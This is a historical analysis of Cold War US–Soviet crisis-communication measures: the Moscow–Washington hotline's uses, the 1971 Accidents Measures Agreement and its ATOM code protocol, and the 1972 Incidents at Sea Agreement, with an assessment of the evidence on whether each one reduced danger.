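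At 11:31 Kosygin wrote that he had contacted Damascus, as Johnson had asked. Johnson's last message reached Moscow at 11:59, and by then the fighting was ending. The two leaders had exchanged six messages in just over three hours.

The hotline's contribution to this outcome is hard to judge. Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop, so the crisis might have ended that day anyway. The line let Johnson answer Kosygin's ultimatum calmly and in private, but it also gave Kosygin a quick way to deliver it. Thompson later gave much of the credit to Johnson for staying calm, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

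The speed of the exchange also carried a risk. Moscow had told a KGB officer to sound out an American official about how the United States would react to Soviet intervention, but the two did not meet until lunch that day, too late to affect the leaders' decisions. If the morning's exchange had gone badly, Soviet leaders would have had to decide whether to intervene without the officer's report.

### Later uses, from Kissinger to Carter

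The table lists publicly known uses of the hotline described in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Miller, Simon, Simon and Simon, 2020) and *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024). The table is not complete.

| Date | Occasion | What the leaders used the line for |
|---|---|---|
| June 1967 | Arab–Israeli war | Ceasefire talks, explanations and a Soviet ultimatum |
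| 1971 | India–Pakistan war | American pressure on Moscow |
| October 1973 | Arab–Israeli war | Calming tension after an American nuclear alert |
| March 1977 | Arms control talks | An American appeal; Moscow replied through diplomats |
| October 1978 | Lebanese civil war | A request for help and a friendly reply |
| February 1979 | Chinese attack on Vietnam | An American call for restraint, which Moscow dismissed |
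| September 1979 | Soviet troops in Cuba | An American demand, which Moscow refused |
| December 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Mutual accusations |
| December 1980 | Unrest in Poland | An American warning, which Moscow ignored |
| 1984 | Stray Soviet missile | A Soviet explanation |
| 1986 | Relations between the leaders | A 15-page handwritten letter from Gorbachev to Reagan |
| 2016 | American election | A reported warning to Russia against interference |

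In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in the war between India and Pakistan. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, recalled in his memoirs that he and his deputy, Alexander Haig, drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure". Miller observes that the line's creators had not intended it to be used for applying pressure.

President Jimmy Carter started all six hotline exchanges of his presidency. Simon and Simon judge that none concerned a crisis that could have led to war between the superpowers. The first, about arms control, alarmed Soviet officials, who privately asked the Americans not to use the line that way again. The exchange about Lebanon went best. Carter explained that he was trying to restrain Israel and asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to influence Syria. Brezhnev replied warmly the next day.

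The exchange over Afghanistan was the harshest. On 29 December 1979, days after Soviet troops entered the country, Carter called the invasion "a clear threat to peace", demanded a prompt withdrawal and warned that relations would suffer throughout the world. Brezhnev replied the same day that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. He also asked whether Carter had consulted Moscow before massing American warships near Iran. Carter wrote in the margin that the Afghan leaders who had supposedly asked for the troops were dead, and then said in a television interview that Brezhnev's answer was false. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan for nine years.

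Carter and Brezhnev both knew that Soviet troops were in Afghanistan but disagreed about whether the troops should be there, so there was no misunderstanding for the hotline to correct. A year later, after Carter lost re-election, Brezhnev did not answer Carter's message about Poland. Chinese officials later left some American calls unanswered too.

### Do hotlines calm crises?

By the late 1960s, Simon and Simon note, ordinary diplomatic messages travelled as fast as hotline messages or faster. Leaders still used the hotline, so it must have offered them something besides speed, the usual argument for having one.

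Simon and Simon explain the hotline's role in terms of trust. A leader in a crisis may dismiss an honest assurance as a trick. By choosing the hotline, the leader giving the assurance signals a willingness to act as if the two trusted each other, and invites the same in return. They need to set their suspicions aside only long enough to exchange information and look for a way out, even if they don't like or believe each other in general. Simon and Simon think this works when both leaders regard the situation as a crisis, the exchange stays private and between leaders, and they have no existing trust to rely on.

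The newspaper episode of 6 June 1967 fits this theory well, because Moscow acted on a complaint from Johnson that it had largely ignored when diplomats made it. Carter's experience fits too, since he used the line outside superpower crises and discussed one exchange on television. But a simpler explanation of Carter's failures is that he asked for things Brezhnev did not want to give. The theory also rests on only two detailed cases, the wars of 1967 and 1973, and both ended without a clash between the superpowers. Simon and Simon acknowledge this limitation, and say that they often had to judge Soviet behaviour from Western sources because Soviet documents were scarce.

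Simon and Simon's earlier work partly contradicts this. In 2017 they concluded that Soviet leaders in 1967 saw the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many, with no special significance. The line may have gained its special status later, which would explain why Soviet officials took offence at Carter's message in 1977.

Miller is more sceptical, arguing that the hotline is "simply a conduit" that can calm or inflame a crisis depending on what leaders send. Kosygin's ultimatum and Carter's protest over Afghanistan support this view and contradict Simon's claim that every use of the line was conciliatory rather than aggressive. Miller still thinks a hotline is worth having as a kind of insurance.

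Historians are unlikely to settle the question soon. In 2017 the only hotline messages they could easily consult were those from June 1967. They can now study most of Carter's messages, but the text of two is still missing, and both governments keep later messages secret. Soviet records may not help much even if Russia opens its archives, because the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's highest body, recorded its decisions but not the details of its arguments.

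Even with more documents, historians could not know how the June 1967 crisis would have gone without the hotline. Comparing crises in which leaders used it with crises in which they did not would also mislead, because leaders tend to use it when they are already frightened. The hotline could therefore appear to make crises worse even if it did not.

The most convincing evidence therefore comes from small episodes in which a message visibly changed what somebody did. After hotline messages, Moscow dropped a false accusation and Egypt learned about the *Liberty*. The 1984 case may be a third example. Simon reports that a Soviet missile strayed over the Barents Sea towards Hamburg and that a hotline message kept Washington from misreading the launch. If so, it was close to the kind of accident for which CIA analysts in 1961 had thought a hotline would be useful. In all three episodes, one leader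 supplied a fact that the other had reason to want. The record contains no comparably clear case in which a hotline message persuaded a leader to give up something important.

### The upgrades and the line's present state

Engineers have replaced the equipment several times. In 1984 the two governments agreed to add facsimile machines, which could send maps, charts and drawings and were far faster than teleprinters. The encryption resembled that of 1963, but the random key came on floppy disks instead of paper tape, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* shows. The Soviet Union bought its machines, encryption devices and spare parts from the United States. Gorbachev's handwritten letter of 1986 presumably travelled by facsimile, because a teleprinter could not have sent it.

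A dedicated computer network followed. The two countries created it in 2007, and since 1 January 2008 it has allowed them to exchange email.

Doubts about whether the line would work in a nuclear war persisted after its equipment improved. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and the strategic analyst Desmond Ball wrote in 1991 that its designers had not built it to work in war, according to Miller. The line might therefore fail when leaders most needed it to end a war. Both warnings predate the computer network, but Miller sees no reason to think the problem has gone away.

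Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to another line, between the American and Russian militaries. By that November, apart from tests, American commanders had used it only once, to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far*.

It is less clear whether the leaders' own line is still in use. In November 2024 a reporter asked the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, whether the channel created after the Cuban missile crisis was still active. He said no, and that the two presidents now had a special protected channel that could carry video, according to The Star's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* (2024). He added that the new channel had not been used recently. NDTV's *Special US-Russia Hotline To Defuse Crises Not In Use, Says Kremlin* (2024) reported the same statement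 without distinguishing the old line from the new one. Peskov may have meant only that newer equipment had replaced the original. Two months later, Simon still described the hotline as a working email link.

The presidents have since been talking by telephone. In October 2026, according to a report in the Russian government's newspaper (Российская газета, *Песков*, 2026), Peskov said that Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump regularly assured each other they were ready to speak at any moment. They had last spoken on 9 October, mainly about Ukraine. Peskov did not mention the written line.

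## The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed what is usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, which committed them to warn each other of nuclear accidents. The same day they signed another agreement, which added satellite circuits to the hotline. The 1963 memorandum had created the hotline without requiring either leader to use it, but the accidents agreement listed events that each government had to report.

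American and Soviet negotiators worked out the agreement alongside the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which ran from November 1969 to May 1972, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. No single crisis prompted the agreement.

### Two bomber crashes

Two American bomber crashes in the years before the talks had shown that nuclear accidents could happen. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft above the Spanish village of Palomares, and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the fields. Another sank in the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took more than eleven weeks to recover it. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion. But Thule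 also had a radar for detecting Soviet missiles, and a nuclear explosion there might have looked like the start of an attack.

The diplomatic record offers little evidence that these crashes triggered the agreement. The U.S. State Department's history of the agreement mentions technical malfunction, human failure, misinterpreted incidents and unauthorised acts, but not Palomares or Thule. In the Office of the Historian's *Index* to the American papers on SALT, the entry for accidental attacks has a cross-reference to "provocative attacks", a subject that also appears under China, but none to a bomber crash. The accidents probably made officials take the danger more seriously, but that is an inference from the dates.

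### The Soviet proposal about third countries

Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, raised the subject in Vienna on 30 April 1970. His American counterpart was Gerard Smith, who had proposed a direct link to Moscow years earlier while working at the State Department. According to the notes to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970), Semenov wanted safeguards against accidental and unauthorised launches, an agreed course of action if one happened, and measures to reduce the chance of war after a "provocative attack by a third party". His only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol.

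American troops were then entering Cambodia, and Smith thought the Kremlin must have been tempted to suspend the talks. The talks continued, and Smith planned to present American views on accidents and provocative attacks within two weeks of Semenov's statement.

A provocative attack meant a strike by a third country that could draw the two superpowers into war with each other. Semenov later handed Smith a note on the subject at a concert. In July 1970 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the note seemed almost to suggest an alliance against countries that committed provocative acts, according to the Office of the Historian's record of their conversation.

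The obvious third country was China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on their shared border in 1969. In June 1970, Kissinger reported that Moscow's idea of a limited agreement was to allow missile defences only against third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside the sentence, according to a source note in the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

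Kissinger told Dobrynin that he saw two separate problems. He didn't expect much difficulty over the technical means of notification, but he said the cooperative arrangements Moscow was suggesting would significantly change the international order that had existed since the Second World War. He added that Nixon thought such an important political question belonged at a higher level than SALT. Washington had good reason to be cautious, because a joint policy against third nuclear powers could have alarmed Britain and France, which had their own nuclear weapons, and would have damaged any attempt to improve relations with China. In July 1971 Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing.

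Dobrynin said that he had had doubts about the wording himself and that Moscow would drop the clause if the Americans objected. The preamble of the final agreement, in contrast to Semenov's note, describes the agreement as "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country".

### Why the side agreements were finished first

The main talks were stuck on which weapons to limit. Moscow was willing to settle for an agreement on missile defences alone, but Kissinger told Dobrynin in July 1970 that Washington would not separate defensive weapons from offensive ones. The Soviet Union also wanted to count American aircraft stationed within range of its territory.

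The minutes of the National Security Council's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970) show how much harder these questions were than the hotline. On 8 December senior officials met for an hour and spent most of it on the aircraft and on missile defences. They had trouble naming the aircraft. Kissinger wanted to call them "non-limited" systems, then noted that the name would no longer fit once they were limited. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared that if the United States made a concession, every aircraft carrier it sent into the Mediterranean would start an argument with Moscow. He also noted that the United States had already spent $400 million on its missile defence system.

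The officials discussed the hotline for a few minutes. Kissinger described the existing system as relatively slow, dependent on third countries and easy to disrupt, because the United States had only one terminal. Satellites could help, but the officials had not decided whether to propose a new satellite or use commercial ones. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, suggested asking for better reliability without specifying a method. Kissinger turned this into a proposal for a joint technical study, and everyone agreed. He said, "This way at least one thing would come out of Helsinki," referring to the current round of talks.

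The two delegations set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on the hotline. By the summer of 1971 they had resolved the main issues, according to the U.S. State Department.

Neither group had to count weapons or define what qualified as one. Moscow had also offered to give up its most contentious demand, and the White House wanted an achievement. *Nixon and Arms Control*, from the University of Virginia Press, describes political pressure for some kind of arms control settlement, with opposition to the Vietnam War growing and support in Congress for missile defence becoming doubtful. Nixon and Kissinger resorted to secret talks with Dobrynin to break the deadlock over missiles.

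The White House separated the accidents agreement from the rest of SALT on 4 August 1971. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971) relays Nixon's authorisation for Smith to tell the Soviet delegation that the United States would conclude an executive agreement without waiting for the other SALT agreements. The United States still had to consult allies and Congress before signing, although the Senate would not vote on the agreement.

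The signing came 57 days later. The White House announced both agreements on 24 September, and Secretary of State William Rogers and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed them in Washington on 30 September, according to a note to Smith's *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* (1971). In a draft communiqué written that month, Smith still referred to unresolved issues on missile defences. The two governments hoped to settle those by the end of the year but did not do so until May 1972.

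Seventeen months passed between Semenov's statement and the signature, compared with 76 days of negotiation for the original hotline. The accidents agreement took longer partly because an agreement on which events to report needs more definitions than an agreement to lay a cable. But the August decision suggests that Washington had until then expected to complete the accidents agreement together with the others. If so, the deadlock over missiles also caused some of the delay.

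### What the articles require

The U.S. State Department's text of the agreement has nine short articles.

Article 1, on prevention, lets each government decide what safeguards it needs against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Neither has to describe its safeguards to the other.

Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. The article applies only if there is both a possible detonation and a risk of nuclear war, so a serious accident could fall outside it. After a crash like the one at Palomares, in Spain, the United States could have argued that the accident was unlikely to start a war with the Soviet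 Union. That argument would have been weaker after a crash beside the radar at Thule.

Article 3 requires each side to notify the other when its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if the event could create a risk of war. This is an unusual promise between enemies, because a government that fears an attack has to tell the suspected attacker what it has seen. The other side then has a chance to explain before anyone acts.

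Article 4 requires each country to give advance notice of planned missile launches that will extend beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. This is the agreement's only duty to notify that does not depend on a judgement about the risk of war. A Soviet test that began and ended on Soviet soil was exempt, and the article sets no minimum notice period. The 1988 agreement on missile launches covered such tests and set a minimum notice period.

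Article 5 applies to other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each side must act to reduce the risk of misinterpretation, and "may" send or request information. Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages and lets each side choose how to send others. The last three articles provide for consultations, give the agreement unlimited duration and bring it into force on signature.

### Satellites for the hotline

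The second agreement dealt with the weaknesses Kissinger had listed in December 1970. It provided for two satellite circuits and for several terminals in each country, according to Atomic Archive. One circuit used Intelsat, a commercial satellite system, and the other used the Soviet Molniya satellites. Landlines connected the terminals to ground stations near Washington and Moscow, and the satellites carried the signal between the stations. Messages would no longer have to cross several European countries by cable, and if one satellite system failed, the other would still work.

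The satellite circuits could be used before they officially began operating in January 1978. *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis*, a 1977 Department of Defense paper for President Carter's national security adviser, describes them as "highly reliable" and available if necessary. The cable connections had also improved. The main circuit now had two Atlantic cables to London, and a backup ran through Rome. The United States had terminals in the Pentagon, the White House and an alternate command centre in Maryland.

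### One warning, from detection to reply

Hotline messages were still slow for the events listed in the 1971 agreement, because a long text takes time to draft, type, send and translate. On 30 September 1976 the two governments therefore signed a protocol that replaced the most urgent texts with a code word, ATOM, and a number. Each side kept the full agreed text that each number stood for. The protocol took effect on 30 March 1977.

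| Code | Event | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon | Send the information it considers necessary |
| ATOM 222 | Unidentified objects on missile warning systems | Send information urgently |
| ATOM 333 | Interference with warning systems or their communications | Send information urgently |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch of a missile without a nuclear weapon, on a course the other side could misread | Send the information it considers necessary |
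| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident, on which the sender wants an explanation | Send information urgently |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident, on which the sender offers information | Send the information it considers necessary |

Suppose American warning systems detect several unidentified objects heading south over the Arctic in the summer of 1977. Officers in the Pentagon command centre cannot tell whether they are missiles, so they bring the president into an emergency conference. If the president judges that the event could create a risk of nuclear war, Article 3 applies and the president approves a warning. The duty officer in the Pentagon then calls the White House Situation Room to confirm that the text is authentic and has the president's approval, and an operator sends ATOM 222.

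In Moscow the code stands for a complete message that warning systems have detected unidentified objects, that this could create a risk of nuclear war, and that the United States requests urgent clarification and will send more information as soon as possible. The Soviet Union must then urgently send any relevant information it has. If the objects are pieces of a Soviet test missile that went off course, Moscow may already have sent ATOM 444.

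The Department of Defense estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. American officials did not know how Moscow delivered messages to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, but experience suggested that they reached him extremely quickly. Translating a Soviet message had typically taken about ten minutes. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so sending the warning and translating the answer could take half of that time. The rest would have to cover detection, the president's decision and Moscow's search for an explanation. Missiles from a submarine close to the American coast would leave far less time.

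The code saved time on the American message, but it could not make a Soviet denial believable. That problem was one of the doubts CIA analysts had about a direct link in 1961.

### Use, discretion and value

Nobody outside the two governments knows how often they have sent warnings under the agreement. The Department of Defense noted in 1977 that presidents had chosen not to release information about their use of the hotline, except for the 1967 messages.

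Two later cases show how hard it is to judge the agreement's effect. On 9 November 1979, a training tape caused an American warning computer to show a large Soviet attack. Officers found the mistake within minutes. None of President Carter's six known hotline exchanges concerned the false alarm. The United States may have had no duty to report it, because there were no objects in the sky, but the warning system had briefly shown the kind of threat that Article 3 was meant for. In 1984, Moscow used the hotline to explain a stray Soviet missile. The incident resembles the event behind ATOM 444, but Moscow's message is still secret, so its connection to the agreement is unknown.

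The two governments maintained the agreement. Besides the 1976 protocol, they signed a "common understanding" about it in June 1985 at a session of the Standing Consultative Commission, the body that reviewed their arms agreements, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported. They also reaffirmed its obligations in the preamble to the 1988 launch agreement, which Russian Life (2009) reproduces. This suggests that officials valued it, though reaffirming an old promise takes little effort.

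Defenders of the 1971 agreement see it as a practical way for rivals to cooperate without settling their larger disputes. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) treats it as a model for a US–China agreement on AI incidents. Sceptics doubt the channel the agreement depends on. Miller quotes an analysis of nuclear risks, according to which hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to want the crisis resolved.

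The sceptics' point is serious because the government with the information decides whether an accident could lead to war, and its rival may never learn about it. A leader could therefore hide an embarrassing accident without an obvious violation. But the agreement does help a leader who wants to prevent a misunderstanding, by providing a working channel, wording agreed in advance and a rival obliged to respond. The 1976 protocol made these messages faster but still let the government with the information decide whether to send them.

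## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It set rules for how their warships and military aircraft behaved near one another, gave the two navies their own channel for complaints, and required them to meet every year. A navy could not easily hide that it had broken the rules, because a near-collision at sea has witnesses on both sides. Under the accidents agreement of September 1971, by contrast, a government could keep quiet about an event and its rival might never find out.

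### A game of chicken

In the 1950s American aircraft flew close to Soviet territory, and sometimes over it, to locate radars. More than a hundred airmen died in the resulting clashes, according to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea*, a book by the naval historian David Winkler. The confrontation spread to the oceans in the mid-1960s, when a growing Soviet fleet began to follow American carrier groups around the world. Winkler's paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) describes how Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares, dazzled lookouts with searchlights and manoeuvred dangerously while carriers were launching aircraft.

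The Americans did similar things. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who led the US Navy in the early 1970s, called the encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken" and admitted that both sides played it. He had done so himself in the Baltic in 1962, as captain of the USS *Dewey*. The Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, complained that American warplanes shadowed cargo ships to intimidate them.

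The American public learned of the problem in May 1967. On 10 May the destroyer USS *Walker*, which was hunting submarines with a task force in the Sea of Japan, collided with a Soviet destroyer. The United States protested to the Soviet embassy, but the next day a different Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker*. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, wanted the government to consider letting the Navy open fire when Soviet ships behaved this way.

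On 16 April 1968, President Johnson's administration proposed talks on safety at sea. The following month a Soviet bomber crashed near the aircraft carrier USS *Essex*, but Moscow still did not take up the proposal.

### Why Moscow changed its mind

The Soviet Union answered on 10 November 1970, after almost 31 months. Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet foreign ministry told Boris Klosson, who was running the American embassy in Moscow, that the "competent organs" were ready to talk.

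The two men were meeting about Edward Scherrer, an American general whose aircraft had strayed over the border from Turkey in bad weather on 21 October and landed by mistake in Soviet Armenia. The Soviet Union had held him and his companions for almost three weeks. Klosson guessed that the Soviets wanted to make a friendly gesture after this quarrel. He also wondered whether they were reacting to the previous evening's collision between the British carrier *Ark Royal* and a Soviet destroyer, which had killed Soviet sailors. Winkler rejects the collision as an explanation because no bureaucracy reacts overnight, and he thinks the Scherrer affair affected only the timing.

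He finds deeper reasons in the Soviet navy's rapid growth. Captain Robert Congdon, a member of the American delegation, recalled that at a reception in Leningrad in October 1971 he tried to talk to a young Soviet commander whose hands were shaking. An older officer took him aside and explained that the navy had given command of its new missile ships to men in their early thirties, who had trained on the new weapons, instead of retraining officers from the old coastal fleet. The navy's leaders now worried that some of these captains lacked maturity and skill in handling ships.

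The Soviet merchant fleet had grown too, from two million tons of capacity at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million by the early 1970s, and Western navies could threaten it almost anywhere. The Soviet navy also ranked low among the country's armed services and would gain prestige as the only one with a direct relationship to its American counterpart.

Winkler, citing the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, writes that harassment had helped Moscow challenge Western dominance of the oceans and, near Soviet coasts, show displeasure at the presence of Western ships. Steve Kime, a former American naval attaché in Moscow, suggested to Winkler that an agreement was a better way to gain status than harassment, because it obliged the US Navy to treat the weaker Soviet fleet as an equal.

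Kime's explanation helps account for the long delay. The *Walker* collisions and the *Essex* crash showed the danger clearly but did not lead Moscow to negotiate, so fear of an accident was probably not enough. Still, most of the evidence about Soviet motives comes from Americans. Congdon told his story two decades after the reception, and McKinney criticises Winkler's book for using almost no Russian sources.

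### Eighteen days of talks in eighteen months

| Date | Step | Interval that ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 May 1967 | Soviet destroyers collide with the *Walker* | – | – |
| 16 April 1968 | United States proposes talks | Trigger to proposal | About 11 months |
| 10 November 1970 | Soviet Union accepts | Waiting time | Almost 31 months |
| 25 May 1972 | Both governments sign | Negotiating time | About 18½ months |
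| 14 May 1973 | First yearly review opens | Set-up time | Just under 12 months |

The last figure is an upper limit, because captains could start following the rules at once. Sources disagree on some of the earlier dates. The Federation of American Scientists puts the American proposal in March 1968 and the first round of talks on 1 October 1971. Winkler bases his date for the proposal on a State Department record and places the first round in mid-October.

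During the negotiations, the delegations met for only two sessions of nine days each, according to William D. Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Korniyenko had suggested meeting in early 1971, but Washington was not ready. On 19 February the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study of the military, intelligence and legal issues, including the interests of allies, due by 8 March. The talks did not open until October. McKinney describes Washington's preparations as laborious, but a study due in under three weeks cannot by itself explain the seven-month delay.

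John Warner, the Under Secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation to Moscow. His hosts assured him that the delegation would avoid the usual obstacles because the Soviet navy was running the visit. The two chairmen signed a provisional text that met all the major American objectives. In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (1971), Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council staff relayed Warner's warning that the Soviets would expect something on encounters between aircraft before giving final approval. They had agreed to postpone the subject, which Warner had no authority to discuss.

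That led to another American study, due on 8 December. Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, asked for the likely Soviet positions on military aircraft and a plan for the second round. He also asked whether an agreement should be an understanding between the two navies or between the two governments.

The hardest disagreement was over a Soviet proposal to set a minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, partly because their intelligence officers needed to get close. Soviet intelligence could inspect American warships during their hundreds of visits to foreign ports, when they let people on board, but Soviet ships were much less accessible. The Americans also worried about setting a precedent for international negotiations on the law of the sea. Members of the American side later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal was probably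 an honest attempt to solve a real problem.

Moscow dropped its demand for fixed distances on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute by Moss, a researcher at the U.S. Naval War College. The agreement therefore describes how captains should behave without setting numerical limits. Moss thinks the case for such limits has since become stronger. Radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure, and modern sensors reduce the need to get close. American commanders also have a duty to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, and a fast, low pass by an attack aircraft gives them very little time to judge intent. A fixed limit would make some breaches obvious, although a pilot could still behave threateningly just outside it.

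The agreement also had no rules for encounters between submarines, because the United States insisted on leaving them out. A submarine is valuable because the enemy does not know where it is, and a captain who had to keep a set distance from another submarine or signal to it would give away the boat's position. Rules for AI or autonomous systems could face a similar problem wherever a country's advantage depends on secrecy.

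The second round of naval talks took place in Washington in May 1972, the same month Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong and other North Vietnamese ports that Soviet cargo ships used. The Soviet Union protested but did not break off the talks. The most likely reason is the summit due to begin in Moscow on 22 May, where the two leaders planned to sign the treaty limiting missile defences and the interim agreement on offensive weapons. Soviet leaders had already decided that these agreements mattered more than showing solidarity with Hanoi, and cancelling a small technical negotiation while keeping the summit would have made little sense. The mining may also have made rules at sea more attractive to Soviet leaders. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that one option after North Vietnam's spring offensive was to harass Soviet merchant ships on their way to Cuba.

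The summit also set a deadline, and McKinney credits it with giving the talks urgency and legitimacy. Warner, by then Secretary of the Navy, signed the agreement with Gorshkov.

### The rules, and one encounter with and without them

The agreement's central duty is to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, quotes its phrase "remaining well clear". Ships must not manoeuvre in ways that hinder the other side's formations, or in busy waters where internationally recognised schemes separate the traffic. A ship on surveillance may follow its target but must avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance".

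Crews also may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They may not launch objects towards those ships or shine lights at their bridges, where a dazzled officer could steer into danger. Pilots must approach ships with great caution and may not perform aerobatics over them or drop hazardous objects near them.

Ships manoeuvring close together must use recognised international signals and warn other vessels when submarines are exercising nearby. Each government also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

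Suppose an American carrier is landing aircraft in the eastern Mediterranean in 1970. It has to hold a steady course into the wind, and some of the pilots are low on fuel. A Soviet destroyer approaches from the right. Under the ordinary rules of navigation, a ship must give way to another crossing from its right, so the destroyer's captain can force the carrier to turn and claim to be following the rules. The destroyer then turns its guns towards the carrier. The American captain must either abandon the landings or risk a collision, and also decide whether the guns are a taunt or the start of an attack. If the ships collide, the two governments exchange protests and each blames the other's captain.

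In 1974 the same carrier signals that it is landing aircraft. The Soviet captain now has orders to stay clear, and not to point guns at the carrier or interfere with its formation. The agreement could not physically stop an aggressive captain from closing in and causing a collision. But the Americans would know that the captain was breaking the Soviet navy's own rules, and the US Navy would report the details to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. The attaché would pass them to Gorshkov's staff, who could give the captain new orders. Both navies would discuss the case at their next annual review.

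The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, recounts how Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel, head of the American delegation, prepared his team by banning bragging and spying, demanding complete honesty, and telling them to admit that "the Russians could be right". The Soviet delegation's luggage then went missing on the way from New York. When the Soviet admiral, Vladimir Alekseyev, angrily asked where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Weinel never understood why he said this, but Alekseyev praised his honesty for the rest of the visit.

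The meeting also produced a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, in which each side promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships. That dealt with part of Gorshkov's complaint about the treatment of Soviet cargo vessels.

### Did the number of incidents fall?

American officials and historians agree that the 1972 accord reduced incidents at sea. Winkler writes that incidents "dropped off substantially" during its first decade. McKinney, summarising Winkler's book, reports a dramatic decline in their number and severity. In 1985 John Lehman, President Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, who had little sympathy for the Soviet fleet, said their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s".

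These statements don't include yearly counts. Charles Bogart, in another review of *Incidents at Sea*, notes that Winkler lists some 250 adversarial encounters, but a historian's list depends on which records survive and does not give a rate. The records also depend on what captains decide to report. In March 2022, the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* told commanders that they were underreporting incidents with Russia and that the resulting "incomplete picture" weakened the American position at the yearly reviews. It added that an encounter could break the agreement even if officers considered it safe and professional, and that they might miss a simulated attack from beyond visual range. If reporting was still this uneven after fifty years, comparisons between the 1960s and the 1970s may be unreliable.

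Cases in which a complaint changed behaviour are more convincing. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that Lehman said in 1983 that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed its own procedures after Soviet officers objected to the way American fighters closed in on their bombers.

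A harder case followed that September. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, near Sakhalin Island, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel, and the interference stopped. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who took part in many of the reviews, found the Soviet delegation unusually open and conciliatory at the next review, in May 1984.

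Several other factors may explain the general decline. Relations between the two governments improved in the early 1970s, and Soviet captains gained experience. The ships may also have met less often for a time. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes several quiet years before changes in American policy and strategy brought the fleets into closer contact again. Governments also adopted new international collision regulations in October 1972. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which opposes a similar agreement with China, argues that these regulations and other arrangements are enough to prevent incidents today.

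Better relations cannot explain the whole record, because relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 while conduct at sea stayed mostly professional. The collision regulations also poorly explain changes in conduct that had little to do with collisions, such as those Lehman described. The agreement probably reduced harassment, but nobody can say by how much.

### The review that went ahead after Afghanistan

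The yearly meetings nearly stopped in 1980. That April, the landing ship USS *Harlan County* was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents followed before the end of the month. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the next review, which was due in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already considered postponing it because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

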